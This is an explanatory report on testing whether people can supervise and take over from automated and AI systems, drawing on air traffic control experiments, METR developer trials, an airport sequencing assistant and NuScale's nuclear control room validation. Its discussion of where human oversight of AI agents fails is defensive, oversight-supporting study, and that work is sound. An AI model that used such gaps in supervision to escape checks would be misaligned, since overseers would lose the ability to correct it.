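# Assessing whether people can supervise and take over from automated and AI systems

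## What the assessment of human supervisors has to establish

People supervise many automated systems. Pilots watch autopilots, drivers sit at the wheel of cars that steer themselves, radiologists review the findings of image-reading software, and programmers approve or refuse the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own. An operator is anyone who supervises such a system while it runs. An assessment of operators has to establish whether they can do what the safety of the system requires of them.

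The assessment has to establish whether supervisors can catch a system's failures before they do harm, because the argument that the system is safe usually depends on it. No manufacturer can promise a system that never fails, so laws, company policies and product warnings all rely on the claim that a person is watching and will step in. That claim is about what people actually do, and it can be false. In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports, that people largely cannot do the supervising those policies expect, and that the policies can create a false sense of security. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

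### The chain behind "a person will step in"

The claim bundles together several smaller ones, and each can fail separately. Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions. Three concern monitoring: the relevant information has to be available, and the operator has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The other two concern intervention: the operator has to be capable of acting, and a workable action has to exist. For testing it is handier to follow the order of events, starting from the failure:

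1. The operator notices that something is wrong. Some sign of the trouble has to reach them, and they have to pick it out from everything else in front of them.
2. The operator understands what the system is doing and what it will do next.
3. The operator decides in time, which means early enough for the action and the machine's own response to take effect.
4. The controls work, including under the conditions that the failure has created.
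5. The operator has permission to use the controls, and need not first find a superior who is elsewhere.
6. The operator's action leaves matters better than the system would have left them.

The first five links all have to hold on the same occasion. Suppose each held in 95 percent of the failures in which the earlier ones had held. All five would then hold in about 77 percent of failures (0.95^5), and nearly a quarter of failures would go uncaught although no single link looked weak. The figures are made up, but because the rates multiply, a good result on one link is little evidence about the whole chain.

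Sometimes a condition for successful intervention, such as enough time to respond, is missing. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah examined ten rear-end crashes from a study of autonomous-vehicle accidents. In three of them, the driver could have prevented the collision by braking harder. In the other seven, the car would have had to slow at more than 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), and they classed intervention as impossible because the hazard appeared too late for the car's speed. Better training might have helped the drivers in the first three crashes, but it could not have helped those in the other seven.

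The sixth condition is easy to forget because people tend to picture the operator correcting a machine and seldom picture the operator spoiling a correct result. Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. An operator catches 80 of those errors but also overrides 2 percent of the 9,900 correct outputs, which creates 198 new errors. With the 20 missed errors, the total is 218, more than double what the system would have produced alone. Human supervision can still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless override (here, about two and a half times as much), as may often be the case in medicine or aviation, but this has to be calculated. Gaube and colleagues count the risks that human intervention introduces as part of the problem, and their most demanding standard of effective oversight is that person and system together outperform either alone.

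### Two ways for control to pass

Operators take control through either an intervention or a handover, and Sherry and Bashatah give an example of each. In an intervention, the operator sees something wrong and acts without being asked. In their example, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software comes up a ramp where two lanes become one, fails to merge, and heads for the car on its right. The driver has to notice this and take the wheel. In a handover, the system reaches a limit and passes control to the operator. Their example is Air France flight 447, which was flying through a storm over the ocean at night when ice intermittently blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to take over while receiving a stream of error messages.

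Interventions and handovers are difficult at different steps. No signal precedes an intervention, so the outcome depends on whether the operator notices the problem. A handover normally comes with a signal, which makes noticing easy, but the operator then has to work out from scratch what is happening, in conditions already too difficult for the automation. Sherry and Bashatah observe that response times can have long tails (most people respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer), especially when the automation hands off to the operator. Because the difficulties differ, good results on handovers do not carry over to interventions. The same driver may have to cope with both, for example when a car signals for a takeover at roadworks and, a mile later, misreads a lane marking without any warning.

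### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Whether operators step in depends partly on how much they trust the system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard account. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the operator accepts the system's output or control, checks it, overrides it or takes over. A driver trusts her satnav if she thinks it gives good directions, and relies on it when she takes the turn it gives her.

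Trust affects how much operators rely on automation, but Lee and See note that workload, confidence in their own ability, their grasp of the situation and shortage of time do too. An operator can trust an automatic mode but leave it off because switching it on is too much trouble, and a driver who distrusts her satnav may still follow it through an unfamiliar city because she has no map. Because operators' trust does not always match their behaviour, a trust questionnaire cannot replace observing what they do.

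Appropriate reliance means accepting the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A driver relies on a satnav appropriately if she follows it along an ordinary route but ignores it when it directs her into a street that closed that morning. Lee and See, following earlier work, call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused a faulty automated navigation system, letting the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where workers rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A test has to detect both. If the system gives only correct outputs during the test, an operator who accepts everything without looking will get a perfect score.

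Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the absence of an alert, in place of one's own checking. For example, someone might skip proofreading a letter because the spelling checker has underlined nothing, and send it with "form" where "from" should be. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this tendency and the closely related one of complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency sets in when the operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A trial in which the operator only has to watch the system may therefore overstate how well people supervise it. Visible activity is not enough to show good supervision either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, points out that a user can keep prompting, reviewing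 and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgment.

### Why supervising is hard

The idea that automation makes the operator's job harder goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process plants. It describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines a person's ability to do either.

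Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Making operators write down readings at intervals does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which holds the readings steady until the controller can no longer compensate. By the time the operator sees the trend, it is past controlling.

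Operators lose the skills they need to take over when they don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people who have only ever monitored may never acquire it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had learned the work by hand, which the next generation would not have. The loss of skill matters more because operators take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more than average skill.

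Supervisors also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act immediately on an automated plant doesn't have this time and must decide with very little information.

A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, even with practice and a better display. The owners of a plant install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, and for the same reason the operator cannot keep up with it. At best, the operator can judge whether a decision looks broadly acceptable. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an impossible task. She recommended spells of manual control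 in each shift, simulator training, and automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. An assessment of human supervisors must also be able to conclude that a system should not be built.

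Four decades later, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same argument to AI agents. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of these systems wears down the attention, skill and critical thinking needed to supervise them. It is a position paper that collects existing evidence and reports no new experiment. Some of the more direct evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues, in a study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648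 procedures in the three months after. That is a large drop for so short a period, but neither doctors nor patients were randomly assigned, and a change in the mix of patients or the season could account for some of it.

Much laboratory research suggests that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope simulator, and they argue that their data contradict it. Critics respond that the simulation and its measures were too limited to support such a strong conclusion. The dispute is about how large these effects are among trained professionals in real control rooms. Laboratory studies cannot settle that for any particular workplace, so Bainbridge's mechanisms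 are best treated as a list of hazards to look for in each system.

### How assessors test the claim, and when

Task analysis, one of the four parts of an assessment, breaks the operator's work into steps and records the information, time, skill and controls that each step needs. Analysts learn this by watching and interviewing people who do the work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes what can happen when they don't. An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of problems that appeared only there.

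Comprehension testing checks whether operators understand what the system is doing, what it will do next and what its limits are. One method is to describe a situation and ask the operator to predict the system's behaviour, which is harder to bluff than a question about whether they feel they understand it.

In abnormal scenarios, operators face a fault, an unusual condition or a wrong output. Assessors record what they do and how long they take to recover control.

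Authority analysis identifies, for each decision, who may make it, who has the information, means and time to make it, and who answers for the result. Gaube and colleagues used a hiring system to test their template for documenting oversight. They found two people formally in charge of oversight and a risk that neither would take responsibility.

Developers' human-factors teams assess whether people can supervise a system during its design, when moving a control or adding a display is still cheap, and regulators assess it at approval. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an aircraft manufacturer to show through tests, inspections and documents that a design meets its standards. Its guidance also covers the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots recognising a failure. Sherry and Bashatah object that the test criteria date from the 1960s, when operators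 gave the automation commands rather than merely watching over it.

Military testers generally run developmental tests early in a programme and operational tests as the system matures. The National Academies committee thought this sequence was reasonable for systems that behave the same way every time but unsustainable for AI, because developers keep changing the software after testing ends. It called for tests with users before each update, especially when the update changes what the operator sees or how the system behaves.

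Once a system is in use, organisations can log its odd and mistaken behaviour, and accident investigators can examine serious failures. These investigations come after the harm has happened, but the operators involved had no idea a failure was coming, which is hard to reproduce in a planned test.

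## Ratings against behaviour: an air traffic control experiment

The easiest way to assess whether operators can supervise a system is to have them try it and then rate it in a questionnaire. A high score looks like evidence that the arrangement is safe. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, recorded both ratings and behaviour in the same people, so their experiment gives some idea of how well ratings predict behaviour.

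### What the instruments ask

Usability scales measure how easy users find a product to use. The System Usability Scale, probably the best known, has ten statements on topics such as ease, complexity and confidence. Users mark how far they agree with each, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. None of the statements concerns what the user would do if the system were wrong.

On a trust scale, people rate how far they agree that a system is, for example, reliable or deceptive. Their ratings show how attitudes differ between groups or change over time, but not whether the trust is deserved, because that depends on how the system performs. A driver may give a car with driver assistance the highest ratings and still expect it to brake in situations where it will not.

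The usual workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and success. A high score is a clear warning, but a low score is ambiguous because an operator who has stopped checking the automation also finds the work easy.

Some questionnaires ask operators to rate their own situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next. An air traffic controller who has overlooked an aircraft is unaware of the mistake, and may sincerely rate their awareness as excellent.

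Freeze-probe tests avoid this problem by asking questions that have right answers. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks, for example, which aircraft are at the same altitude and which two will come too close if nobody acts. The experimenter can then check each answer against the simulator's record of the traffic. However, the method interrupts the work, may penalise operators who rightly look things up instead of memorising them, and can teach people what to watch. It also does not measure whether operators act in time, since an operator may know that two aircraft are converging and still respond too late.

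### Two degrees of automation

The 204 participants were students at the University of Western Australia, each in charge of a simulated sector of airspace. They accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them off as they left, and watched for conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft on course to break the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. About eight aircraft were on the screen at a time. The three half-hour scenarios together contained 30 conflicts and 18 near misses, in which two aircraft came close but kept the minimum separation.

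Half the participants had a lower degree of automation. The software highlighted all pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant judged which pairs would conflict and intervened. For the other half, the software identified the conflicts itself, sent one aircraft of each pair up 1,000 feet and logged the change. Both versions dealt with 24 of the conflicts and failed on the same six. The indicator showing that the automation was active did not change when it failed, so participants had to find these six without a prompt and resolve them by hand. They had practised doing so for half an hour beforehand, and part of their pay depended on performance.

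Every three minutes the program paused the task and asked participants to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task from 1 to 10. The failures came about three minutes after some of these pauses, so the researchers could test whether ratings given before a failure predicted whether participants resolved the conflict and how long they took.

Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the automation had missed. An aircraft flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum horizontal separation. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved.

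The slower group trusted its automation more, by 0.95 standard deviations, about twice the gap in response time (0.46). Its workload and engagement were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. Someone choosing between the two versions by trust and workload ratings would probably have picked the higher degree of automation, even though the operators using it were slower to catch its mistakes.

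That might still have been the right choice. Participants with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms, trying to separate aircraft that were not in conflict. The simulator rejected those commands, so they did no harm, but in real airspace a needless climb can create a new conflict. The researchers also did not measure how well each group handled routine conflicts. Their result is about recovery from failure, so it does not show which version would be safer overall.

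### Which ratings predicted a missed conflict

The researchers separated how a participant's average rating compares with the group's from how her ratings just before a failure compare with her own average. Suppose a participant's trust ratings average 6, the group's average is 7, and her last two ratings before a failure are both 8. She generally trusts the automation less than the average participant, but at that moment she trusts it two points more than she usually does. The table gives the results per point on the scale, with both groups combined.

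| Rating | One point above the person's own average | Personal average one point above the group's |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Odds of resolving the conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 | No reliable effect |
| Fatigue | Odds fell by a factor of 1.40 | Odds fell by a factor of 1.13 |
| Trust | Odds rose by a factor of 1.36 | No reliable effect |
| Engagement | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

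For a participant who normally resolves 80 percent of missed conflicts (odds of 4 to 1), one extra point of workload would lower that rate to about 70 percent (2.3 to 1). None of the four ratings predicted response time when the researchers analysed the groups together, although response time was the measure on which the two kinds of automation differed.

With the lower degree of automation, the 2025 experiment found that rising trust went with more resolved conflicts. With the higher degree, it found no effect of trust. These results don't fit the simple view that more trust means more complacency, or the team's earlier experiment. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022) used the same higher degree of automation and found that participants with average or high trust became slower to intervene as their trust rose. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that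 the 2025 participants with the lower degree of automation had learned to predict what the software would highlight, so their trust reflected understanding. That is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. The workload result also changed, from no effect in the first experiment to a clear one in the second.

Both experiments drew on the same student population, and the response times and accuracy were similar. If a trust rating can mean different things in two such similar studies, no particular score can serve as a pass mark for safe supervision.

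The experiment has limits. Its participants were students with about an hour's training, not controllers, and its automation missed a fifth of all conflicts, which would be intolerable in a real control room. The experiment also did not measure situation awareness, because the sessions were already long and full of interruptions. The usual explanation for the slower responses is that people lose track of what the automation handles for them. A freeze-probe test could have checked this, but without one it remains a guess.

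### What people cannot report

The system works normally for most of a trial. Both groups in the experiment accepted and handed off nearly every aircraft, and did so equally fast. An assessor who averaged performance on these routine tasks would have concluded that the groups were equally good. The 12-second difference appeared only in the six failures, which took up a small part of the 90 minutes. Averaging the workload ratings also hides useful information, because a rise in a participant's rating shortly before a failure predicted missed conflicts, while their average over the whole session did not.

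Participants in this experiment found out when they had missed something, because an alarm sounded once two aircraft were too close. Many operators get no such feedback, and someone who accepts a wrong recommendation without noticing will rate the system as if the recommendation had been right.

People can also misjudge their own performance even when they are well placed to judge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, which evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use them. Afterwards, they estimated how much the tools had helped.

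The programmers forecast that the tools would cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they believed the tools had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers logged their own times, with screen recordings to check that they kept to the rules, so the measured times and the estimates were both self-reported. But logging the hours spent on a finished task is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under the other condition, because each programmer did each task only once. Operators face the same difficulty when they answer a questionnaire about whether a system makes them safer.

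The trial measured speed, not supervision, and the slowdown it found may be out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the programmers who valued AI most were unwilling to work without it.

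In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. Nobody timed their work, so any error in that figure is unknown. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap in the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

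The survey asked about gains in several ways, and the answers agreed moderately well with each other. METR points out that this agreement does little to establish whether the answers are true. Trust scales have the same limitation. In the air traffic experiment, the single trust question correlated with a longer trust questionnaire. This is good evidence that both measured the same attitude, but no evidence that people with that attitude supervise well.

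### What ratings are good for

Questionnaires and interviews do reveal things that performance data miss. METR learned how badly its second experiment was biased largely by asking the programmers, 30 to 50 percent of whom said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The recorded times could not have revealed this because they covered only tasks that entered the experiment.

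In the 2025 air traffic experiment, participants were more likely to miss the next failure after their reported workload rose. An assessor can therefore use a rise in reported workload to identify where in a scenario to look for problems, but not to predict how large those problems will be.

People are also good at saying what annoys or confuses them. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes tests of an assistant that proposes the order in which aircraft land and take off at Alicante, a single-runway airport. Eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience used the prototype in a full-scale simulator, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour, and then gave interviews. They liked its explanations and valued it as an extra safety net, but they wanted changes in the order to stand out more,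 complained of lag, and asked what the blinking symbols and exclamation marks meant. Some found its advice too cautious, which is a likely reason for disuse, because controllers may stop consulting a tool that they think wastes runway time. These comments gave the designers a list of things to fix before anyone depended on the system.

The interviews could not establish whether controllers would catch the assistant's mistakes, which Stroeve and colleagues say "has yet to be tested". This matters particularly here because when the assistant proposes a new order, the display blinks for ten seconds, and the new order stays unless the controller acts. A controller who was looking out of the window may turn back without realising that the sequence has changed, and clear an aircraft for take-off while another is about to land.

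### What aviation frameworks ask for

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI assistants by how much they do on their own. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes the six categories, which range from software that only supports a person to software that runs everything with no possibility of human intervention. The Alicante assistant is in the third, 2A, in which the AI helps operators achieve their own goals. In the next category, 2B, the AI can take the initiative and negotiate with its human colleagues. The paper treats the move from 2A to 2B as the point where AI may become more than another form of automation. It also sets out 165 requirements for designers, including ones on the roles of person and machine, training and error handling.

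Requirements like these draw attention to things that a satisfaction score leaves out. The Alicante designers worked through a later version in a day. One item was whether the AI can show how uncertain its advice is. It could not, and the designers agreed that they might add this. But a design can also meet a requirement on the basis of an untested assumption. Another item was whether the human is responsible for overriding the AI or taking over if it fails. The designers answered that a controller who notices the AI failing can change the sequence or switch the AI off. The requirement counted as met, although it was not known whether the controller would notice.

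Stroeve and colleagues propose a more demanding procedure. Assessors set criteria for acceptable performance in each area, such as safety, human factors and liability. They list conditions that can vary in operation, including distracted controllers, unusual winds and a sudden breakdown of the assistant, and combine them into critical scenarios. Then they rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence cannot distinguish between two levels, they must record both, so that averaging does not hide the gap in the evidence.

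One of their methods, a hazard and operability study, involves going through the operator's work step by step and considering what happens if a step is missing, late or incorrect. Controllers who did this for the Alicante assistant worried more about a false warning than a missing one. If the assistant failed to spot a fast-approaching aircraft, they expected to rearrange the traffic themselves, perhaps a little late, but a false warning could lead them into a dangerous sequence. By the end of the session they felt confident that they could compensate for the failures they had identified. That confidence was another self-assessment, and one recommendation from the session was to check it by putting errors into a simulation.

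The framework adopts that recommendation by calling for wrong advice to be planted in the simulator to see how often controllers detect it. It also calls for testing the assistant's arrival predictions on data from real operations, because its developers used simulated flights for training. On the evidence so far, Stroeve and colleagues concluded that the assistant was not ready for testing in an operational environment. Their framework is unproven, since nobody has compared its results with those of other methods, and it does not cover generative AI or systems that keep learning in use.

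A trial with planted errors also needs more participants than a usability study. If eight controllers each received one piece of wrong advice and all eight caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.69^8 is about 0.05). Giving each controller several errors would produce more data, but after the first one or two they would be watching for more. The trial would also have to include plenty of correct advice and count how often controllers rejected it, much as some studies of radiologists record both the mistakes that advice corrects and the ones it causes.

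## A nuclear control room: task analysis and full validation

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a nuclear reactor small enough for a plant to run up to twelve side by side. Each reactor, or module, would produce 50 megawatts of electricity, and one crew would run them all from a single control room. American staffing rules do not cover control rooms with more than two reactors. They also require a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, which would mean twelve operators for a full plant. NuScale proposed six operators in 2015 and asked for approval to use three in 2020.

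The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was responsible for the decision. It reviews control rooms against a guide called NUREG-0711, which divides the designer's work into twelve elements. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a 2020 evaluation of the six-operator plan, covers these elements one at a time. The first is project management, where reviewers check that the human-factors specialists have the authority to change the design. The later elements range from reviewing the lessons of earlier plants to monitoring operators at work. Most elements supply material for the next, so an early omission can pass unnoticed into the screens, procedures and tests. According to an earlier edition of the evaluation, the second phase of the review left 23 open items, all of which NuScale later addressed.

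### Dividing the work between people and machines

Designers begin by reviewing operating experience, so that they don't repeat old mistakes. No plant like NuScale's had ever run, so the company also studied drones, oil refineries and remote medicine. It interviewed staff at existing nuclear plants and observed a Canadian control room that runs four reactors. The application did not make clear whether this work had covered the problems of running several reactors at once, so the NRC asked, and NuScale replied with examples.

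Designers next allocate the plant's functions, which are the things it has to do to stay safe or produce power, such as removing heat from the fuel. They break each function into smaller ones and assign each of these to people, to automation or to both. NuScale automated work that was repetitive, needed a fast response or would put a person in danger. Other work was shared, for example by having automation act only once the operator consents. The NRC accepted more automation than other American plants have, partly because the automation keeps the workload manageable with twelve modules.

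Where NuScale gave a function to automation, the operator's role was typically to monitor the automation and take control if it failed. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to this role. One of NuScale's sample tables did not explain how the operator would know that the automation had failed. The NRC accepted this because NuScale's database recorded the information operators would need and the task analysis would add to it.

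### A task analysis, row by row

A task analysis under NUREG-0711 records the information, controls, time, skill and number of people that a task needs, as well as the alarms involved. NuScale's time estimates included thinking, talking to colleagues, moving between screens and waiting for the plant to respond.

Analysts use human reliability analysis to identify which of these tasks matter most, by estimating how likely operators are to fail at them and what would follow. NuScale identified two with its risk model. Operators do not have to act in any design-basis event, an accident that the plant's designers are required to plan for. The two important actions arise only in rarer accidents in which several safety systems have failed. One is to add water to the containment, the vessel around the reactor, before the fuel is damaged.

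The example below concerns an action of this kind. An electrical fault has upset all twelve modules, and a supervisor and two operators are stabilising them when module 7 starts to lose water and its automatic cooling fails. The steps and their times are made up, but the 30-minute limit is the shortest time the NRC gives as available for NuScale's two important actions.

| Step | Cue and information | Decision and action | Time required (time left of 30 minutes) | Possible error and recovery |
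|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Module 7's alarm sounds among many others. The overview screen shows its water level falling. | Operator 1 decides that this alarm comes first and calls it out. | 2 minutes (28 left) | Operator 1 takes the alarm for part of the general upset. The supervisor spots it when checking the safety displays of all the modules. |
| Understand | Water level, pressure and valve positions in module 7 | Operator 1 decides whether the automatic cooling has failed or is merely slow. | 6 minutes (22 left) | Operator 1 keeps waiting for the automation. The procedure gives a water level at which waiting must stop. |
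| Divide the work | The condition of the other eleven modules | The supervisor leaves operator 1 on module 7 and gives operator 2 the rest. | 2 minutes (20 left) | Both operators attend to module 7. Each repeats the assignment aloud, so that the supervisor can correct it. |
| Act | The procedure for adding water, which opens from the alarm | Operator 1 opens the valves and starts the pump. | 5 minutes (15 left) | Operator 1 uses the controls for module 8. Operator 2 checks the module number before the pump starts. |
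| Confirm | Flow into module 7 and its water level | Operator 1 decides whether enough water is arriving or the crew needs another supply. | 10 minutes, mostly waiting (5 left) | Operator 1 sees the pump running and assumes that all is well. The procedure asks for a rising water level. |

The crew finishes in 25 minutes, so the task looks feasible. But the check in the fourth row depends on operator 2, who is looking after eleven other modules. If operator 2 is too busy to check and operator 1 sends the water to module 8, nobody finds out until module 7's level fails to rise. Repeating the last two steps takes another 15 minutes, for a total of 40, which is too late. An eight-minute interruption from another module would also put the crew over the time limit, even if nobody made a mistake.

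The time available matters just as much, so the same screens and people can be adequate for one accident and inadequate for another. In the most demanding case, the crew has about 90 minutes from the start of the accident to add water to the containment, according to the published version of NuScale's three-operator staffing plan (NuScale, 2021). With 90 minutes, the crew in the example could send water to the wrong module, discover and correct the mistake, and still have 50 minutes left.

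NuScale's task analysis defined the time available as starting when the task starts. If that means when the operator begins working on it, the calculation leaves out the time the operator took to notice the problem. With twelve modules sounding alarms, noticing it could easily take longer than the two minutes in the table.

NuScale timed crews performing the two important actions in a simulator. If a crew used more than a set share of the time available, the whole scenario counted as a failure. The NRC judged the time margins reasonable because the actions were simple and operators could perform them from the control room by following a procedure. The public version of the NRC's evaluation redacts the percentages, so outsiders cannot tell how much spare time NuScale required.

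### From six operators to three

A task analysis gives a first estimate of how many people the crew needs. To check the estimate, NuScale put crews through deliberately busy scenarios in a full simulator of the twelve-module control room. It tested the six-person crew over two weeks in August 2016, and the NRC audited one of those weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2018, NuScale carried out the integrated system validation, which tests the complete control room with its crew and procedures. It tested the three-person crew separately in May 2019.

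| Test | Crews | Scenarios | What NuScale wanted to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing test, 2016 | Two crews of six | Three, run by both crews | Six operators can handle the busiest conditions |
| Integrated system validation, 2018 | Three crews of six | Twelve | The complete control room supports safe operation |
| Revised staffing test, 2019 | Two crews of three | Three new ones, run by both crews | Three operators can handle the busiest conditions |

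A crew of three had no shift technical advisor. The NRC introduced this post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island so that every shift would include someone with engineering expertise to advise the supervisor. NuScale reviewed the 32 tasks that its task analysis had given the advisor, and had 27 after removing duplicates and splitting some of the others. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the supervisor already shared, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were notifications that could wait. NuScale gave the tasks to the supervisor, who in a crew of three is also the shift manager.

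In theory this adds little work, but it removes a person whose job was to stand back and question the others' actions. NuScale argued that operators now learn the relevant engineering in their own training. The NRC did not accept better training as sufficient by itself, but agreed to drop the post because the plant also needs so little from its operators, the displays do much of the advisor's monitoring, and a second senior operator can give advice. That operator also works the controls, but after watching recordings of the 2019 test, the NRC concluded that the workload left this person free enough to help.

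### Interface, procedures and training

Designers use the task analysis to work out what the screens have to show. NuScale's control room has an overview of trends in all twelve modules and a display of each module's critical safety functions, the few conditions that keep its fuel safe. Alarms link directly to the procedures for responding to them. During the 2016 test, the power of one module rose unexpectedly, and the NRC's observers saw the operators notice the change within seconds of it appearing on the display. This is encouraging evidence for the "notice" row of a task analysis, although the operators knew they were in a test.

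NUREG-0711 also covers procedures and training, but the NRC leaves most of that work to the company that will own the plant and reviews it when the company applies for a licence. The test crews therefore used NuScale's procedures and training. Before the 2018 validation, they spent 260 hours in the classroom and 120 in the simulator, and those who returned in 2019 had another 34 hours of training. The NRC's conditions for the three-operator plan list the subjects an owner must teach but don't specify a number of hours. An owner who trained operators much less than NuScale did could not assume that they would perform as well as the test crews.

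### What makes a validation test credible

A designer that runs its own test can make it easier in many ways, often unintentionally, including through its choice of operators. Everyone in the 2016 crews had held an operating licence at another plant, but they had also worked at NuScale, for example on the task analysis. People who helped write the steps of a task are poor judges of whether a stranger could follow them. For the 2019 test, NuScale drew on the crews from the 2018 validation, whom the NRC considered representative of future operators. NuScale said it chose them by location and availability, regardless of how well they had performed. They had no part in developing the test, and NuScale added an observer who was not responsible for the design.

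The scenarios also have to be new to the crews. By 2019 the earlier ones had circulated inside NuScale, so the company wrote three more. A computer drew the initial events at random from a list of high-workload tasks, which made it harder for the designers to favour events they knew the crews could handle. Of the 20 events in the final scenarios, only three had come up in training. The crews still had some advance information, because their refresher course included a list of the actions that operators were assumed to perform within a time limit. Operators of a real plant would know that list too, but they would not have gone over it shortly before an accident.

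NuScale used the three old scenarios as a rehearsal and offered the NRC those results as further support. The scenario files had been on a company drive where participants could have found them. NuScale said it was clear from watching the crews that they had not read the files. The NRC agreed that they were unlikely to have done so, but this judgement provides much weaker assurance than locking the files away would have.

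A fault in an otherwise quiet control room tests little beyond whether the operator knows the procedure. NuScale therefore combined faults with other work. One 2019 scenario led to fuel damage whatever the crew did. Another paired a serious accident in one module with events in a second module. In the third scenario, a single event affected every module and the crew had to shut them down by hand. NuScale also built failures of the automation into the scenarios. Checks like operator 2's in the example are most likely to lapse under these conditions.

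Criteria set in advance stop the designer from deciding afterwards that a poor result was good enough. NuScale set such criteria for the timed tasks. To assess workload, it had the crews fill in NASA's Task Load Index, and a score that met certain criteria led to interviews and a closer look at the observers' notes. NuScale then concluded from "a preponderance of evidence" that the workload was acceptable. This approach leaves more room for interpretation than a time limit does, but a rigid pass mark for workload would be hard to defend because such ratings track performance only loosely.

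Both 2019 crews completed every timed task within its limit. The only unfinished task was administrative, and the crew had put it aside to deal with a fault. Average workload for the three positions ranged from 13 to 21 on a 100-point scale. The highest single score was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario where the crew could not succeed. The crews scored between 90 and 100 percent on questionnaires about the state of the plant.

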